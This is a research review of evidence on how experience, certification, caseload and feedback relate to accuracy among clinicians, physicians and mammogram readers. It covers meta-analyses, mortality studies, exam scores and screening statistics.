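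Spengler and colleagues describe their result as an increase of almost 13% in accuracy, which makes it sound bigger than it is. They probably used a common conversion that turns a d of 0.12 into success rates of 53% for the more experienced group and 47% for the less experienced. Fifty-three is about 13% more than 47, but the difference is only 6 percentage points. If Ægisdóttir and colleagues got their 13% the same way, the advantage of formulas over clinicians is about as small as the advantage of experienced clinicians over inexperienced ones.

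Reactions to the finding depended on what people had expected. Most researchers had concluded that accuracy didn't improve with experience, so a small but reliable effect was slightly good news to them. Clinicians generally believed it did improve. In a response titled *Clinical Judgment Accuracy*, Ridley and Shaw-Ridley called the result disconcerting and said it should be a wake-up call for the profession.

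"Experience" in this meta-analysis covers both education and clinical work. Spengler and colleagues report a positive association for both, and the effect stayed small when they tested whether other features of the studies changed it. The figure of 0.12 combines the two, so an employer can't use it to judge whether a doctorate is worth more than five extra years with patients. Individual studies often can't separate them either, because a psychologist with a doctorate has usually also seen more patients than a student has. Any difference between them could come from the education or the clinical work.

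One likely reason for the small effect is that clinicians often never learn what became of a patient.

### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

Clients and courts usually can't see a clinician's track record, but they can see how sure the clinician seems. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians rated their confidence in their own judgments. Confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.15, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.24. With a correlation of that size, the more confident of two clinicians is also the more accurate about 55% of the time.

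The true correlation may be a little higher, since Miller and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results. Confidence predicted accuracy better when clinicians worked from written materials and when the condition they were judging was more common. It predicted accuracy least well when they made repeated judgments.

Miller and colleagues say that clinicians' confidence is better calibrated than researchers had assumed, but a correlation between confidence and accuracy can't show whether clinicians are overconfident. Suppose one clinician is 95% sure on average and right 65% of the time, while another is 85% sure and right 60% of the time. The more confident clinician is more accurate, but both are far too confident.

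### Facts that the formula leaves out

Defenders of clinical judgment argue that a clinician can notice things that no formula includes. Meehl himself gave the classic example, in which a formula puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction.

The argument is sound for facts as decisive as a broken leg, and the neonatal nurses in Klein's research seem to have had knowledge of this kind. But a clinician who overrules a formula has to tell such facts from ones that only feel as important. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when the information included an interview, even though an interview should help reveal decisive facts by letting the clinician notice a patient's manner and ask about anything unusual. When clinicians do notice something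 valuable, they can often record it as a rating and let the formula use it, as was done with the psychiatric staff's ratings in the early study.

Medicine provides some evidence for the defenders of clinical judgment. In the few studies that compare diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment, the rules have rarely been better. Usually one method misses fewer cases and the other correctly clears more patients. That may only be because the two methods require different amounts of evidence for a diagnosis, as Adams and Brown did with moles.

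### Judgments outside the laboratory

Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients and had to fit their ratings to a bell-shaped distribution that no hospital would use, so critics can fairly say the task was a poor imitation of clinical work. Predictions of whether offenders will commit further crimes are a better test, because professionals make them about real people and courts act on them.

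For a long time, this evidence was weaker than it looked. In 2021, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*. Every review had concluded that structured methods were better than unstructured judgment, but none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions instead of measuring clinicians' judgments.

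Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), which included only studies that tested both methods directly. They found 31 such studies, with 45,673 risk judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did. This is the best recent support for Meehl's conclusion, and it doesn't depend on the old studies of questionable quality.

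The tools make many errors. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal* describes an analysis in which 41% of the people whom the tools classed as high risk for violence went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not. Purely statistical tools did no better than "structured professional judgment", in which a professional rates a fixed list of risk factors and then makes the final decision. This suggests that clinicians may get most of the benefit of a formula while still making the decision themselves, as long as they consider the same facts about every person.

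### How much experience the studies compare

Perhaps the most serious objection to the finding that experience improves accuracy only slightly is range restriction, since many studies compare trainees with slightly older trainees. If a d of 0.12 came from comparing people two years apart, and they kept improving at the same rate, clinicians twenty years apart would differ by a d of 1.2, and the more experienced one would be more accurate about 80% of the time. Learning rarely continues at a steady rate for that long, but the average is still hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the groups were in experience. Spengler and colleagues acknowledge that the limited range of experience in these studies is a problem.

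One of the largest effects in their collection came from a study without this problem. Lambert and Wertheimer (1988) compared people with no clinical experience to people with a lot and found an effect size of 1.71, which means the experienced person would be more accurate in about 89 of 100 pairs. Several researchers think the greatest improvement comes between no experience and some, and this study fits that view, though it can't establish it alone. A clinic that followed this evidence would require training and give much less weight to whether a trained applicant had worked for ten years or twenty.

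## Physicians' years in practice and certification

Unlike many studies of clinical psychologists, research on physicians covers whole careers, from the first years after training to the fourth decade of practice. Much of it finds that doctors who have worked longer do worse.

### Fifty-nine articles on years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, searched for studies published between 1966 and mid-2004 that related the quality of doctors' work to their age or years since graduation. They treated age and years in practice as interchangeable because the two are so closely correlated. They found 59 articles containing 62 evaluations. The table sorts the evaluations by what the researchers measured and how the results changed with doctors' age or years in practice.

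| Result with more years | Knowledge | Diagnosis, screening and prevention | Treatment | Patient outcomes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse on every measure | 12 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| Worse on some, no difference on others | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No difference | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Better on some, no difference on others | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
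| Better on every measure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 24 | 19 | 7 | 62 |

Older doctors did better on every measure in only one evaluation, a survey of 422 primary care doctors about whether they advised patients to exercise.

The table doesn't show how large the decline is, because Choudhry and colleagues classified results by statistical significance and couldn't pool such different measures. Some of the individual studies indicate its size. Among 289 internists who had earned their certificates 5 to 15 years earlier, exam scores and years since certification correlated at −0.3, so the more recently certified of two internists would score higher about 60% of the time. Among 275 heart bypass surgeons, years in practice and patients' death rates correlated at 0.22. The outcome study that Choudhry and colleagues consider strongest covered 39,007 heart attack patients and found 0.5%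 higher mortality for each year since the doctor's graduation. The estimate's standard error was 0.27, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 1%.

Few of these researchers set out to study experience. Many included age as one background variable among several and may not have reported age when it made no difference, which would make the decline look more common than it is. But 21 of the 32 studies that focused on doctors' characteristics also found worse performance with age on at least some measures.

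Most of these studies did not measure accuracy. The studies of diagnosis, screening and treatment mainly measured adherence to guidelines, such as whether doctors ordered a recommended test or prescribed aspirin, but a doctor can order every recommended test and still misread the results. The knowledge studies come closest to measuring accuracy, because most of their questions had established answers.

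Patient outcomes depend on many things besides the doctor. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of the US medical licensing exam, attributes 5% of the variation in patients' risk of dying in hospital to physicians and 12% to hospitals. A real difference in skill between two doctors may therefore produce only a small difference in their patients' death rates.

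### Three explanations for the decline

One explanation for the decline is ageing. *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* notes that older people have more trouble retrieving what they know and learning new skills. Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors acquire a "toolkit" during training and don't regularly update it. The decline could also come from how researchers score doctors. If a guideline changes and older doctors keep following the previous one, researchers will mark them down even if their patients do just as well.

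These explanations imply different patterns. Ageing should impair performance mostly late in a career. Outdated training should matter earlier, and mainly in areas where medicine has changed. If the difference comes from the scoring, older doctors should follow guidelines less often, but their patients should be as healthy as those of younger doctors.

There is good evidence that outdated training is part of the explanation. Most of the internists in the study with the −0.3 correlation were too early in their careers for ageing to be a likely cause. Three of the twelve knowledge studies were about HIV and AIDS, which nobody who trained before the 1980s could have learned about in medical school. In a survey of 610 doctors who treated diabetes, recent graduates used home glucose monitoring, the haemoglobin A1c blood test and eye examinations more. They were no more likely to check blood pressure,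 weight or feet, which are older parts of an examination, but almost every doctor did these checks, so there was little room for a difference.

In at least one case, flawed scoring doesn't explain why older doctors scored lower. In a survey of 1,211 doctors about heart attacks, those under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in the preventive use of lidocaine, which trials had discredited. The older doctors' lower scores therefore reflected real mistakes. Scoring may partly explain lower scores elsewhere, since guidelines sometimes conflict and Choudhry and colleagues accept that adherence to them isn't always a reliable measure of quality.

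### Physician age and deaths in hospital

Studying deaths avoids the problem of changing guidelines. In *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) examined 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 or over, treated by 18,854 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital care). Hospitalists usually work scheduled shifts, so a patient's doctor depends largely on when the patient arrives. This makes it less likely that older doctors had sicker patients, and patients' recorded characteristics were similar across doctors' age groups.

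Tsugawa and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients:

| Doctor's age | Patients who died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% |
| 60 or over | 12.1% |

If the doctors' age group caused the difference, moving 77 patients from the oldest group of doctors to the youngest would prevent one death.

These results suggest that scoring alone doesn't explain the decline, but they don't show whether the cause is ageing or outdated training. A patient's odds of dying rose by 3% for every ten years of the doctor's age below 60 and by 22% for every ten years above it, which is roughly what ageing would produce. However, hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s. Many of the oldest hospitalists may have switched from primary care, while the youngest trained for hospital work from the start.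 If so, today's young hospitalists may not get worse as they age.

The link between age and deaths also depended on how many patients a doctor treated:

| Admissions per year | Change in the odds of death per ten years of doctor's age |
|---|---|
| Under about 90 | 19% higher |
| About 90 to 200 | 6% higher |
| Over about 200 | 1% higher (not statistically significant) |

Treating many patients may keep a doctor's skills and knowledge current. Tsugawa and colleagues point out that doctors whose skills are fading may also treat fewer patients, because they cut back or are encouraged to leave busy posts. The older doctors who remained busy would then be those who had stayed good. In either case, a doctor's age is a poor reason for concern if the doctor still treats many patients.

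### Later reviews and the difference between surgery and medicine

*Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (Ajmi and Aase, 2021) reviewed 52 studies published after Choudhry's search ended, and its results were very different from Choudhry's. Of 63 evaluations, 27 found that more experienced doctors did better on at least some measures, 22 found no difference and 14 found that they did worse.

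The two reviews counted different things, so comparing them doesn't show that experienced doctors have improved since 2004. Ajmi and Aase counted the number of cases a doctor had handled as experience, along with age and years in practice. They also included measures such as cost, waiting times and patients' complaints. Experience looked most useful for safety, where six of eleven studies found that experienced doctors did better and none found that they did worse. Four of those six studies covered only surgery.

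Studies that separated the effects of years in practice and caseload had conflicting results. Among 356 cardiologists who performed heart procedures, those with larger caseloads had fewer patient deaths, while years since medical school made no difference. Among chest surgeons, those over age 45 had lower patient death rates than younger surgeons, regardless of caseload.

A large study of births suggests that doctors keep improving for thirty years, with most of the gain coming early. Ajmi and Aase report that complication rates in the study fell by 0.21% for each year of a doctor's first decade in practice, 0.11% for each year of the second and 0.05% for each year of the third.

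Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, found a similar contrast between surgery and other medicine in 17 studies covering 7.3 million people. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, though the differences were inconsistent and often not statistically significant. The three studies of non-surgical care provided evidence that younger doctors' patients had lower mortality. Heybati and colleagues rated none of the 17 studies as having low risk of bias.

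An earlier meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, seems to contradict Heybati and colleagues. In it, patients of older surgeons had 14% higher mortality than patients of middle-aged ones, and patients of young surgeons had 2% higher. The definition of "older" may explain part of the disagreement. Some of the surgical studies that Heybati and colleagues reviewed counted surgeons as older from age 45, which groups surgeons in their prime with those close to retirement.

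Surgeons may gain more from experience because manual skill improves with repetition and they see many complications within days. An internist who prescribes an outdated drug may never get such clear feedback.

### Studies that test diagnosis

These reviews contain little about whether experienced doctors make more accurate diagnoses. Choudhry and colleagues thought this was possible but noted in 2005 that nobody had tested it rigorously. Radiologists are easier to study because researchers can check their readings against biopsies and later cancers.

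One survey in Choudhry's collection tested diagnosis using written cases. The odds that a psychiatrist would correctly diagnose depression were 41% lower for each additional ten years of age or practice. If one psychiatrist had an 80% chance of being right, another with ten more years would have about a 70% chance. But four national experts had set the correct answers by consensus, so some of the gap could reflect a disagreement between generations about what counts as depression.

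Ajmi and Aase describe two studies with opposite results. In one, which covered endoscopic examinations of 104,618 patients, doctors less than nine years out of training had a 6% higher detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, than doctors 27 to 51 years out. Nobody knew how many adenomas each doctor missed, so the comparison depends on the two groups having similar patients.

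In the other study, colleagues reviewed 829 emergency cases that had ended badly or raised concerns, looking for errors in the doctor's reasoning. Doctors with at least a year and a half of experience were about a third less likely to have made such an error than those with less experience. This is consistent with rapid learning early in a career, but it doesn't show whether doctors with thirty years of experience make fewer errors than those with ten.

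*Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* reports that older doctors were worse at recognising when a study's abstract claimed too much. Doctors who had led research projects were better at it, but they also tended to be too critical of sound abstracts, so they had higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Research experience may have made them more suspicious as well as more discerning.

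### Exam scores and supervisors' ratings

Credentials may be a better guide to a doctor's quality than years in practice. In the United States, new internists complete several years of supervised hospital training, called residency, and then take the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam. Supervisors also rate each resident on a set of skills known as milestones. One might expect these ratings to be more informative than the exam, since supervisors watch residents treat patients for years and the exam tests knowledge for a day.

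Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared milestone ratings with exam scores. They studied 6,898 hospitalists who finished training between 2016 and 2018, and examined patient outcomes across 455,120 hospital stays. Like Tsugawa and colleagues, they accounted for differences between hospitals and patients, and they also adjusted for the doctors' years of experience.

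| Patient outcome | Top quarter of exam scores compared with bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 8.0% lower (interval 3.1% to 13.0%) |
| Readmission within 7 days | 9.3% lower (5.7% to 13.0%) |
| Death within 30 days | 3.5% lower (0.4% to 6.7%) |
| Readmission within 30 days | No significant difference |

These percentages are relative. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction means roughly 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 30-day reduction is a smaller percentage, but more patients had died by then, so it also comes to about 3 per 1,000, which suggests that the benefit lasts.

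The supervisors' overall ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had 2.7% higher seven-day mortality than patients of doctors with low ratings, with an interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. The interval includes a small reduction in mortality, but not one as large as the 8% estimated for the exam. The supervisors' separate ratings of medical knowledge didn't predict the outcomes either.

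Supervisors' ratings of residents' knowledge partly reflect what residents know, but may also contain a good deal of error and bias. Hussaini and Milligan (2016), in *Correlations among evaluation systems of US internal medicine residents*, summarise a study in which knowledge ratings correlated with exam scores. HealthDay's *Milestone Rating System Improved Residency Knowledge Ratings Bias* reports that bias in knowledge ratings shrank after the milestone system came in, but that US-born Black residents still faced a penalty of 0.26 standard deviations.

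Ratings are better at predicting what supervisors can see directly. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, ratings of professionalism and communication predicted how patients later described their doctors' behaviour. A hospital that wants considerate doctors could reasonably use those ratings, even if they don't predict which doctors' patients are most likely to survive.

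The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs the certification exam and has an interest in the result, announced that one can ["draw a straight line"](ABIM) from good exam performance to good patient outcomes.

High scorers may also be more diligent or have trained at better hospitals, so the study doesn't establish that the knowledge on the exam saves lives. An employer can still use the scores to predict which doctors will do well, but coaching doctors for the exam might not save lives.

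### What a score adds to a certificate

Gray and colleagues compared high and low scorers, not doctors with and without a certificate. If, for example, 90% of candidates pass, the bottom quarter of scorers includes the 10% of candidates who failed and another 15% who passed. Those who passed hold the same certificate as the top quarter, so patients can't use it to tell the two groups apart.

The loss of information can be calculated. If scores follow a bell curve and performance rises steadily with them, reducing the score to pass or fail multiplies its correlation with performance by

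φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share who pass, z is the pass mark in standard deviations from the average, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. With a 90% pass rate the factor is about 0.58, so a correlation of 0.3 falls to about 0.18.

Evidence that doctors' knowledge declines after certification suggests that an old exam score is less useful than a recent one. Gray and colleagues studied doctors within about three years of finishing training, so their results don't show that a score at 30 predicts how well a doctor will treat patients at 60. As of Choudhry and colleagues' 2005 paper, ABIM required periodic re-examination only of doctors first certified in 1990 or later. A doctor who had passed in 1985 could still present the certificate as proof of competence twenty years later without having taken another exam.

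## Case volume, years and professional title among mammogram readers

Studies of mammogram readers measure diagnostic accuracy, unlike most studies of doctors' years in practice. Screening programmes regularly offer mammograms, which are X-rays of the breasts, to women without symptoms. The reader, usually a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images), decides whether a woman can wait for her next screening or should come back for more tests.

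When a reader calls a woman back and follow-up tests look suspicious, a biopsy shows whether she has cancer. When the reader clears her, researchers can search cancer registries for a diagnosis made before her next screening. The registry check is weaker because a cancer that nobody discovers in that time counts as a correct all-clear.

Each reader also provides a large number of judgments. In Cornford, Cheung and colleagues' *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), the median English radiologist had read the mammograms of 16,519 women in three years, while the political experts in Tetlock's study made about 100 predictions each.

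### Recall rates and thresholds

The recall rate is the share of women whom a reader calls back. Few mammograms are clear-cut, so a reader judges how suspicious each one looks and recalls the woman if the suspicion passes some threshold. A reader who lowers the threshold will catch more cancers but recall more healthy women.

Suppose two readers examine the same 100,000 women, 800 of whom have cancer. Each reader's suspicion follows one bell curve for women with cancer and another for women without it, and the averages of the two curves are 2.4 standard deviations apart. The readers are therefore equally good at telling the two groups apart, but they use different thresholds:

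| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women recalled | 3,968 (4%) | 7,936 (8%) |
| Cancers found | 594 (74%) | 672 (84%) |

The reader with the low threshold finds 78 more cancers but raises about 50 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. A researcher would judge this reader better by sensitivity alone but worse by specificity alone.

In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Dutch radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 51.5% to 75.0% and tended to be higher among those who recalled more women (correlation 0.75). Months of reading experience had almost no correlation with recall rates (0.11) or with how many cancers the radiologists found (0.06).

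Another Dutch study, *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, had 21 radiologists score their suspicion of cancer from −100 to 100 across 40,829 screens. The researchers used these scores to calculate the effect of different recall thresholds. A randomly chosen woman with cancer got a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it about 91% of the time. The programme recalled only 2.33% of women. Recalling fewer would have missed substantially more cancers, while recalling more would have found few extra.

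### Mammograms read per year

The United States requires readers to interpret 960 mammograms every two years, while England's screening programme requires 5,000 a year. Cornford and colleagues say the English figure originally came from expert opinion.

*US and International Variation in Volume and Performance Measures* describes Buist's 2011 study of 120 American radiologists, who had read 783,965 screening mammograms. Radiologists who read more were no better at finding cancers, but those who read the fewest raised more false alarms. The mix of work mattered more than the amount. Radiologists who read mostly screening mammograms, and few of the diagnostic ones that follow a recall or a symptom, found a smaller share of cancers.

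Hoff and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 2.4 million readings by 121 Norwegian radiologists. *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), reports that false-positive rates fell from 5.3% for radiologists reading 100 mammograms a year to 4% for those reading 4,000. The rate fell more with the total number of mammograms a radiologist had read during the study, from 6.7% at 500 readings to 3.6% at 20,000, while sensitivity stayed at 88% to 89%.

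A higher threshold can't explain this result, because it would also have lowered sensitivity. The gap between the averages of the two bell curves grew from about 2.7 to 3.0 standard deviations. The more practised radiologists were better at recognising healthy breasts, and would give about 3,100 fewer false alarms per 100,000 healthy women.

The English records show a similar pattern. Cornford and colleagues analysed 759 readers and 6.1 million women, and their rates work out as follows per 100,000 women:

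| Women's mammograms read per year | Recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5,800 | 760 | 5,040 |
| 5,000 | 5,300 | 760 | 4,540 |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 770 | 3,730 |

Practice may not be the cause of busy readers' advantage. Cornford and colleagues point out that readers who give fewer false alarms may be encouraged to take on more work. They also didn't know how many years each person had been reading mammograms, so some of the advantage could come from longer careers.

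The Norwegian and English studies had different results for very heavy workloads. Norwegian radiologists who read more than 10,000 mammograms a year found fewer cancers, and Hoff suspects fatigue was the cause. But Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019), in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, note that only a few radiologists read that many. In England, Cornford and colleagues found no drop in cancer detection at high volumes.

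Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, ruled out differences between patients by giving 28 Spanish radiologists the same 200 women's films, 30 of which showed cancer. Twenty-one read mammograms routinely, and the other seven were trainees or read them only occasionally. The two groups had almost the same sensitivity (85% and 84%), but the routine readers had higher specificity (66% against 56%).

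Among the routine readers, those who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year were not significantly more accurate than those who read fewer. This fits the Norwegian results, in which false-positive rates fell mostly at low volumes. The least busy routine reader in the Spanish study had read 1,890 mammograms in the past year, so few of these readers were in the range where extra practice seems to help most. Molins and colleagues studied only 21 people, so they could also have missed a modest benefit.

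### Years of reading

Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of radiologists and radiographers in double reading mammograms*, compared 401 English readers by years of experience, using a year of records that covered 1.4 million mammograms. Their averages translate into these numbers per 100,000 women:

| | Five years or fewer | More than ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 5,800 | 4,800 |
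| Cancers found | 771 | 775 |
| False alarms | 5,029 | 4,025 |

The difference of four cancers could easily be due to chance, but the difference in recalls is statistically significant and spares a thousand women further tests and the wait for results. A hospital that judged its readers only by cancers found would see no benefit from experience.

Readers who recall too many women may tend to give up screening work, which could explain some of the difference. Experienced readers may also read more mammograms each year, and Chen and colleagues compared readers by years of experience without accounting for caseload.

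A year of experience also involves different amounts of practice in different countries. A reader who reads the English minimum of 5,000 mammograms a year reaches 20,000 in four years. The average American radiologist reads 1,777 a year, according to *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, and would need about 11 years. A radiologist who reads the American minimum of 480 a year would need about 42.

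Years of experience may not make up for a small caseload. AuntMinnie's *Reading volume affects mammography performance* describes a study in which 116 radiologists read 60 test cases. Cornford and colleagues report that long experience did not compensate for the lack of practice among those who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year.

Much of the learning happens early. Buist cites a study of 231 American radiologists who read 1.6 million mammograms. For those without specialist training in breast imaging, the odds of a false alarm fell by 11% to 15% a year over the first three years, with no loss of sensitivity. First-year radiologists recalled 33 women for every cancer they found, compared with 24 for radiologists with three years of experience and 19 for those with twenty.

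Radiologists who had completed a fellowship in breast imaging, which is specialist training after residency, had no such learning curve and met the recommended standards in their first year. The fellowship is therefore one of the more informative credentials in this field, although radiologists who choose it may already be more interested in breast imaging or better at it. Only a small minority of American mammogram readers have completed one.

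### Radiologists and radiographers

Radiologists have medical degrees, and radiographers take the X-rays. In England, some radiographers also read screening mammograms after passing a university-accredited course in mammogram interpretation. Two people read each mammogram, and either can be a radiographer.

Chen and colleagues compared 224 radiologists with 177 radiographers. Per 100,000 women, the radiologists found 784 cancers and recalled 5,000 women, while the radiographers found 753 and recalled 5,200. Neither difference was statistically significant.

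The two groups may still differ. If they were identical, a gap of 31 cancers or more would appear by chance about 8% of the time, which is close to the usual cut-off of 5%. Cornford and colleagues' larger study, which includes the same year of records, gives a more precise estimate. Compared with radiologists, "advanced practitioner" radiographers had 2.4% lower odds of finding a cancer, with an interval from 5% lower to no difference. Radiographers may find slightly fewer cancers, but probably no more than 40 fewer per 100,000 women, and the second reader would catch some of those.

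Readers with a more senior title didn't make better decisions. Consultant radiographers have extra training in ultrasound and biopsies, but they recalled more women than radiologists did and didn't find more cancers. If radiologists recall 5% of women, the difference in odds implies that consultant radiographers recall about 5.5%. Cornford and colleagues suggest that greater responsibility makes these radiographers more cautious, but describe this as supposition.

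RSNA's *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage* credits the readers' performance to focused training, regular testing and experience, rather than to a medical degree alone. The English data support a limited version of this claim. Everyone in the comparison had trained to read mammograms, so the results show that a medical degree adds little to that training, but not how radiographers without the training would perform.

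### Feedback on recalled women

In many American clinics, one radiologist reads a woman's screening mammogram and another may examine her if she is recalled. In *Effect of Radiologists' Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, Buist, Anderson and colleagues (2014) used 651,671 screening mammograms read by 96 radiologists to test whether radiologists perform better when they also do the follow-up exams (work-ups) for the women they recall.

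| Own recalls worked up per year | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Women recalled per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 81.1% | 6.7% | 17.4 |
| 26 to 50 | 84.6% | 8.6% | 21.3 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 24.6 |

Buist and colleagues conclude that radiologists could screen better by working up more of their own recalls, and they recommend at least 50 a year. But the radiologists who did more work-ups seem to have used a lower threshold for recalling women, without being any better at telling who had cancer. If suspicion follows two bell curves, as in the earlier example, the averages are about 2.4 standard deviations apart in all three groups.

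The direction of cause is also unclear. A radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms and recalls 10% of the women has 100 recalls to work up, while one who recalls 7% has 70. So a willingness to recall may explain the number of work-ups, instead of the reverse. Buist and colleagues compared each year's work-ups with the following year's accuracy, but this doesn't solve the problem if each radiologist's recall rate stays similar from year to year.

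Even if the work-ups caused the change, a clinic would have to decide whether it was worth making. Women in the study had about 476 cancers per 100,000 screenings. At that rate, moving from the lowest group's figures to the highest group's would mean finding about 28 more cancers per 100,000 screenings and recalling almost 3,600 more healthy women. The actual detection rate rose much more, from 3.1 per 1,000 in the lowest group to 4.5 in the highest, probably because women screened by the radiologists with the most work-ups also had more cancer.

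In Spain, by contrast, Molins and colleagues found that radiologists who got feedback gave fewer false alarms. They counted a radiologist as getting feedback if the team followed up every woman it recalled for further tests. After adjusting for age, caseload and other differences, they found that these radiologists had 37% higher odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman (odds ratio 1.37, interval 1.03 to 1.85).

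This is weak evidence, because only three of the 21 routine readers lacked feedback. Before the adjustment, specificity was 66% with feedback and 64% without, which was not a significant difference. The study can't show whether those three readers did slightly worse because they lacked feedback or for some other reason.

Still, the kind of feedback readers get may explain what they learn. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm point out that most women who return for more tests don't have cancer, so readers who follow up their recalls mainly learn about false alarms. The American radiologists recalled about 22 women for each cancer they found, so about 21 of every 22 recalls were false alarms. A missed cancer may be diagnosed a year later at a different hospital. Screening is therefore a kinder environment for learning about false alarms than for learning about missed cancers.

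### The PERFORMS test sets

Test sets can give readers the missing feedback. Everyone who reads screening mammograms for the NHS must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme in which they read difficult cases with known answers and then see their results. According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, each set contains mammograms from 60 patients. A set can include far more cancers than 60 ordinary screenings, which would probably include none.

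New readers do worse on these tests. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, compared 59 new readers with 726 more experienced readers on the same cases. The new readers detected 72% of the cancers, and the more experienced readers detected 86%.

This seems to conflict with the English records, where readers with five years of experience or less found as many cancers as veterans. But some of them had been reading for several years and may already have caught up. The PERFORMS cases are also chosen for difficulty, so they can reveal differences that would rarely matter in everyday screening, where many cancers are easier to see.

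PERFORMS scores are only weakly related to how people read real patients' mammograms. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (2019) matched the test scores of 447 readers to three years of their screening records. The researchers sorted readers into four groups by whether their cancer detection and recall rates were high or low. Both groups with high detection rates had higher test scores than the group with low detection and high recall. The reported statistics imply that these groups account for only about 4% of the variation in test scores. This may be partly because real detection rates are a noisy measure of skill.

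Test results may also help predict which readers will improve. In *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, a study of 41 readers, sensitivity on a test set correlated at 0.69 with the change in a reader's real cancer detection rate around the time of the first test. Years of reading correlated with that change at 0.37, and specificity at −0.53. Readers whose detection rates rose most therefore tended to flag more of the healthy cases, and some may have found more cancers by recalling more women.

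### General radiologists and breast specialists

Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a July 2026 *Radiology* study by McCabe and colleagues in which the general radiologists had more experience than the breast imaging specialists. The 60 general radiologists had a median of 19 years, and the 35 specialists had a median of 11.

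Without AI software that highlights suspicious images, the general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. With it, they found 4.99, about the same as the 4.76 that the specialists found with it. The software made no significant difference to the specialists' detection rate, which suggests that they were already finding more cancers than the general radiologists, despite having fewer years of experience.

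The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.4%. Per 100,000 women, they found 123 more cancers and raised about 1,200 more false alarms, or about ten for each additional cancer. This ratio is much better than in the work-up study, so the gain probably came from more than a lower threshold for recall.

The general radiologists didn't achieve this result alone. If the software flagged a mammogram that a radiologist had cleared, a breast imaging expert could review it. The study is therefore better evidence for the whole system of software and expert review than for any improvement in the general radiologists' own judgment. The researchers also had no data on the cancers that everyone missed, and the lead author works for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

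### Why the studies disagree

Counting positive and negative findings across studies gives a confusing picture. Allegretto, in *Breast imaging reader characteristics impact performance*, describes Wong and colleagues' review of 28 studies. Thirteen of the studies looked at caseload, and in eight of them busier readers had higher sensitivity. In the large American, Norwegian and English studies, by contrast, busier readers mainly gave fewer false alarms.

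The studies conflict partly because cancers are rare. A reader who screens 5,000 women may see 25 with cancer. If the reader's true sensitivity is 85%, the measured sensitivity will often fall anywhere from about 70% to 100% by chance. The same reader sees 4,975 women without cancer, so if the true rate of false positives is 5%, the measured rate will usually fall between 4.4% and 5.6%. Small studies can therefore measure false-positive rates well but sensitivity poorly. The Norwegian study included more than 6,600 cancers found at screening, so its finding that sensitivity barely changed with practice deserves more weight.

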